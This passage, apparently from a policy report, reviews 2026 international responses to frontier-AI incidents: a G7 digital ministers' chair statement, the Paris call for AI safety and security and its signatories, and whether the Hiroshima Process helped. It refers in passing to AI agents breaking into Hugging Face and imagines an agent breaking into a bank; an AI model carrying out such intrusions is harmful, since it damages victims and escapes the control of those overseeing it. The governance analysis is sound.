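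The digital ministers' online meeting on 20 October dealt most directly with frontier safety. Officially it was a follow-up to the May meeting and to Evian, but the break-ins may well have affected what the ministers discussed. In May they had worried about design flaws, security vulnerabilities and malicious users. In the October statement, the French chair added concern about unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the need for G7 members to coordinate how they share information about incidents as well as risks.

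According to 春夏冬's account of the statement, the chair preferred to use existing work, and listed the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, the main standards bodies and the OECD's working party on AI governance. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that the Hiroshima Process needed to respond nimbly to new risks, and offered to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing.

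The ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group to help four existing G7 groups coordinate, including during serious, fast-moving incidents. Each of the four deals with part of the problem: one on digital technology, one made up of national cybersecurity agencies, the financial authorities' Cyber Expert Group, and a cyber group under the foreign ministries. An agent that broke into a bank through a flaw in widely used software could concern all of them. The idea is reasonable, but the ministers discussed it only as one option among several and did not decide to set up the group. A chair's statement is also weaker than a joint declaration, because it is the presidency's account of a discussion and does not commit the other members to its wording.

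### The Paris call

President Macron then gathered a different set of governments and companies in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories on 9 November. The companies include OpenAI, which developed the agents, and Hugging Face, which was their victim.

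They called for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. They also promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format. That would make companies' testing easier to compare than it is in the Hiroshima reports.

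The Paris signatories went further than the Code on oversight. They committed to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. They also agreed to supervision by those authorities and evaluation by independent outsiders. The commitment is voluntary, though, and will have little effect in a country whose authorities have no standards for frontier models.

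France and Canada were the only G7 countries to sign on the day. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign, and neither did Japan, which started the Hiroshima Process. Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI did not sign either. The declaration remains open to new signatories. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the UK, which also had not signed, wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027.

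### Whether the frameworks helped

Supporters of the Hiroshima Process can point out that by October governments already had an agreed list of dangers, a common description of what developers should do at each stage, and an OECD team collecting reports. The Paris signatories credited the process, along with the Seoul commitments and other meetings, with laying the groundwork for cooperation. 春夏冬 adds that creating a new organisation would have started a contest over its design and leadership, which the G7 could avoid by building on its existing work. The process was also still attracting members. The Friends Group had reached 70 countries and regions by August, and the Partners' Community 52 organisations by October.

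On a less favourable view, the frameworks had no visible part in any of the urgent decisions. The United States restricted Anthropic's models on its own authority, METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, California went to court, and Australia found out late. The digital ministers discussed the need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about incidents, which the G7 had already asked for in 2023.

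The summer's events fit the less favourable view better. Shared terms probably made the October statement and the Paris call easier to write, but there is little sign that they made governments act sooner. The October meeting came three months after the Hugging Face attack. Before either break-in, the finance ministers, who work outside the Hiroshima Process, had agreed to exchange more information about frontier models.

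A high-level group might help the G7 respond faster next time, particularly if a crisis involved more than one ministry. The group alone would not have helped Australia, which is not a G7 member. The French chair described its role as coordinating the G7's own officials. Those officials can only coordinate a response to incidents they have heard about.
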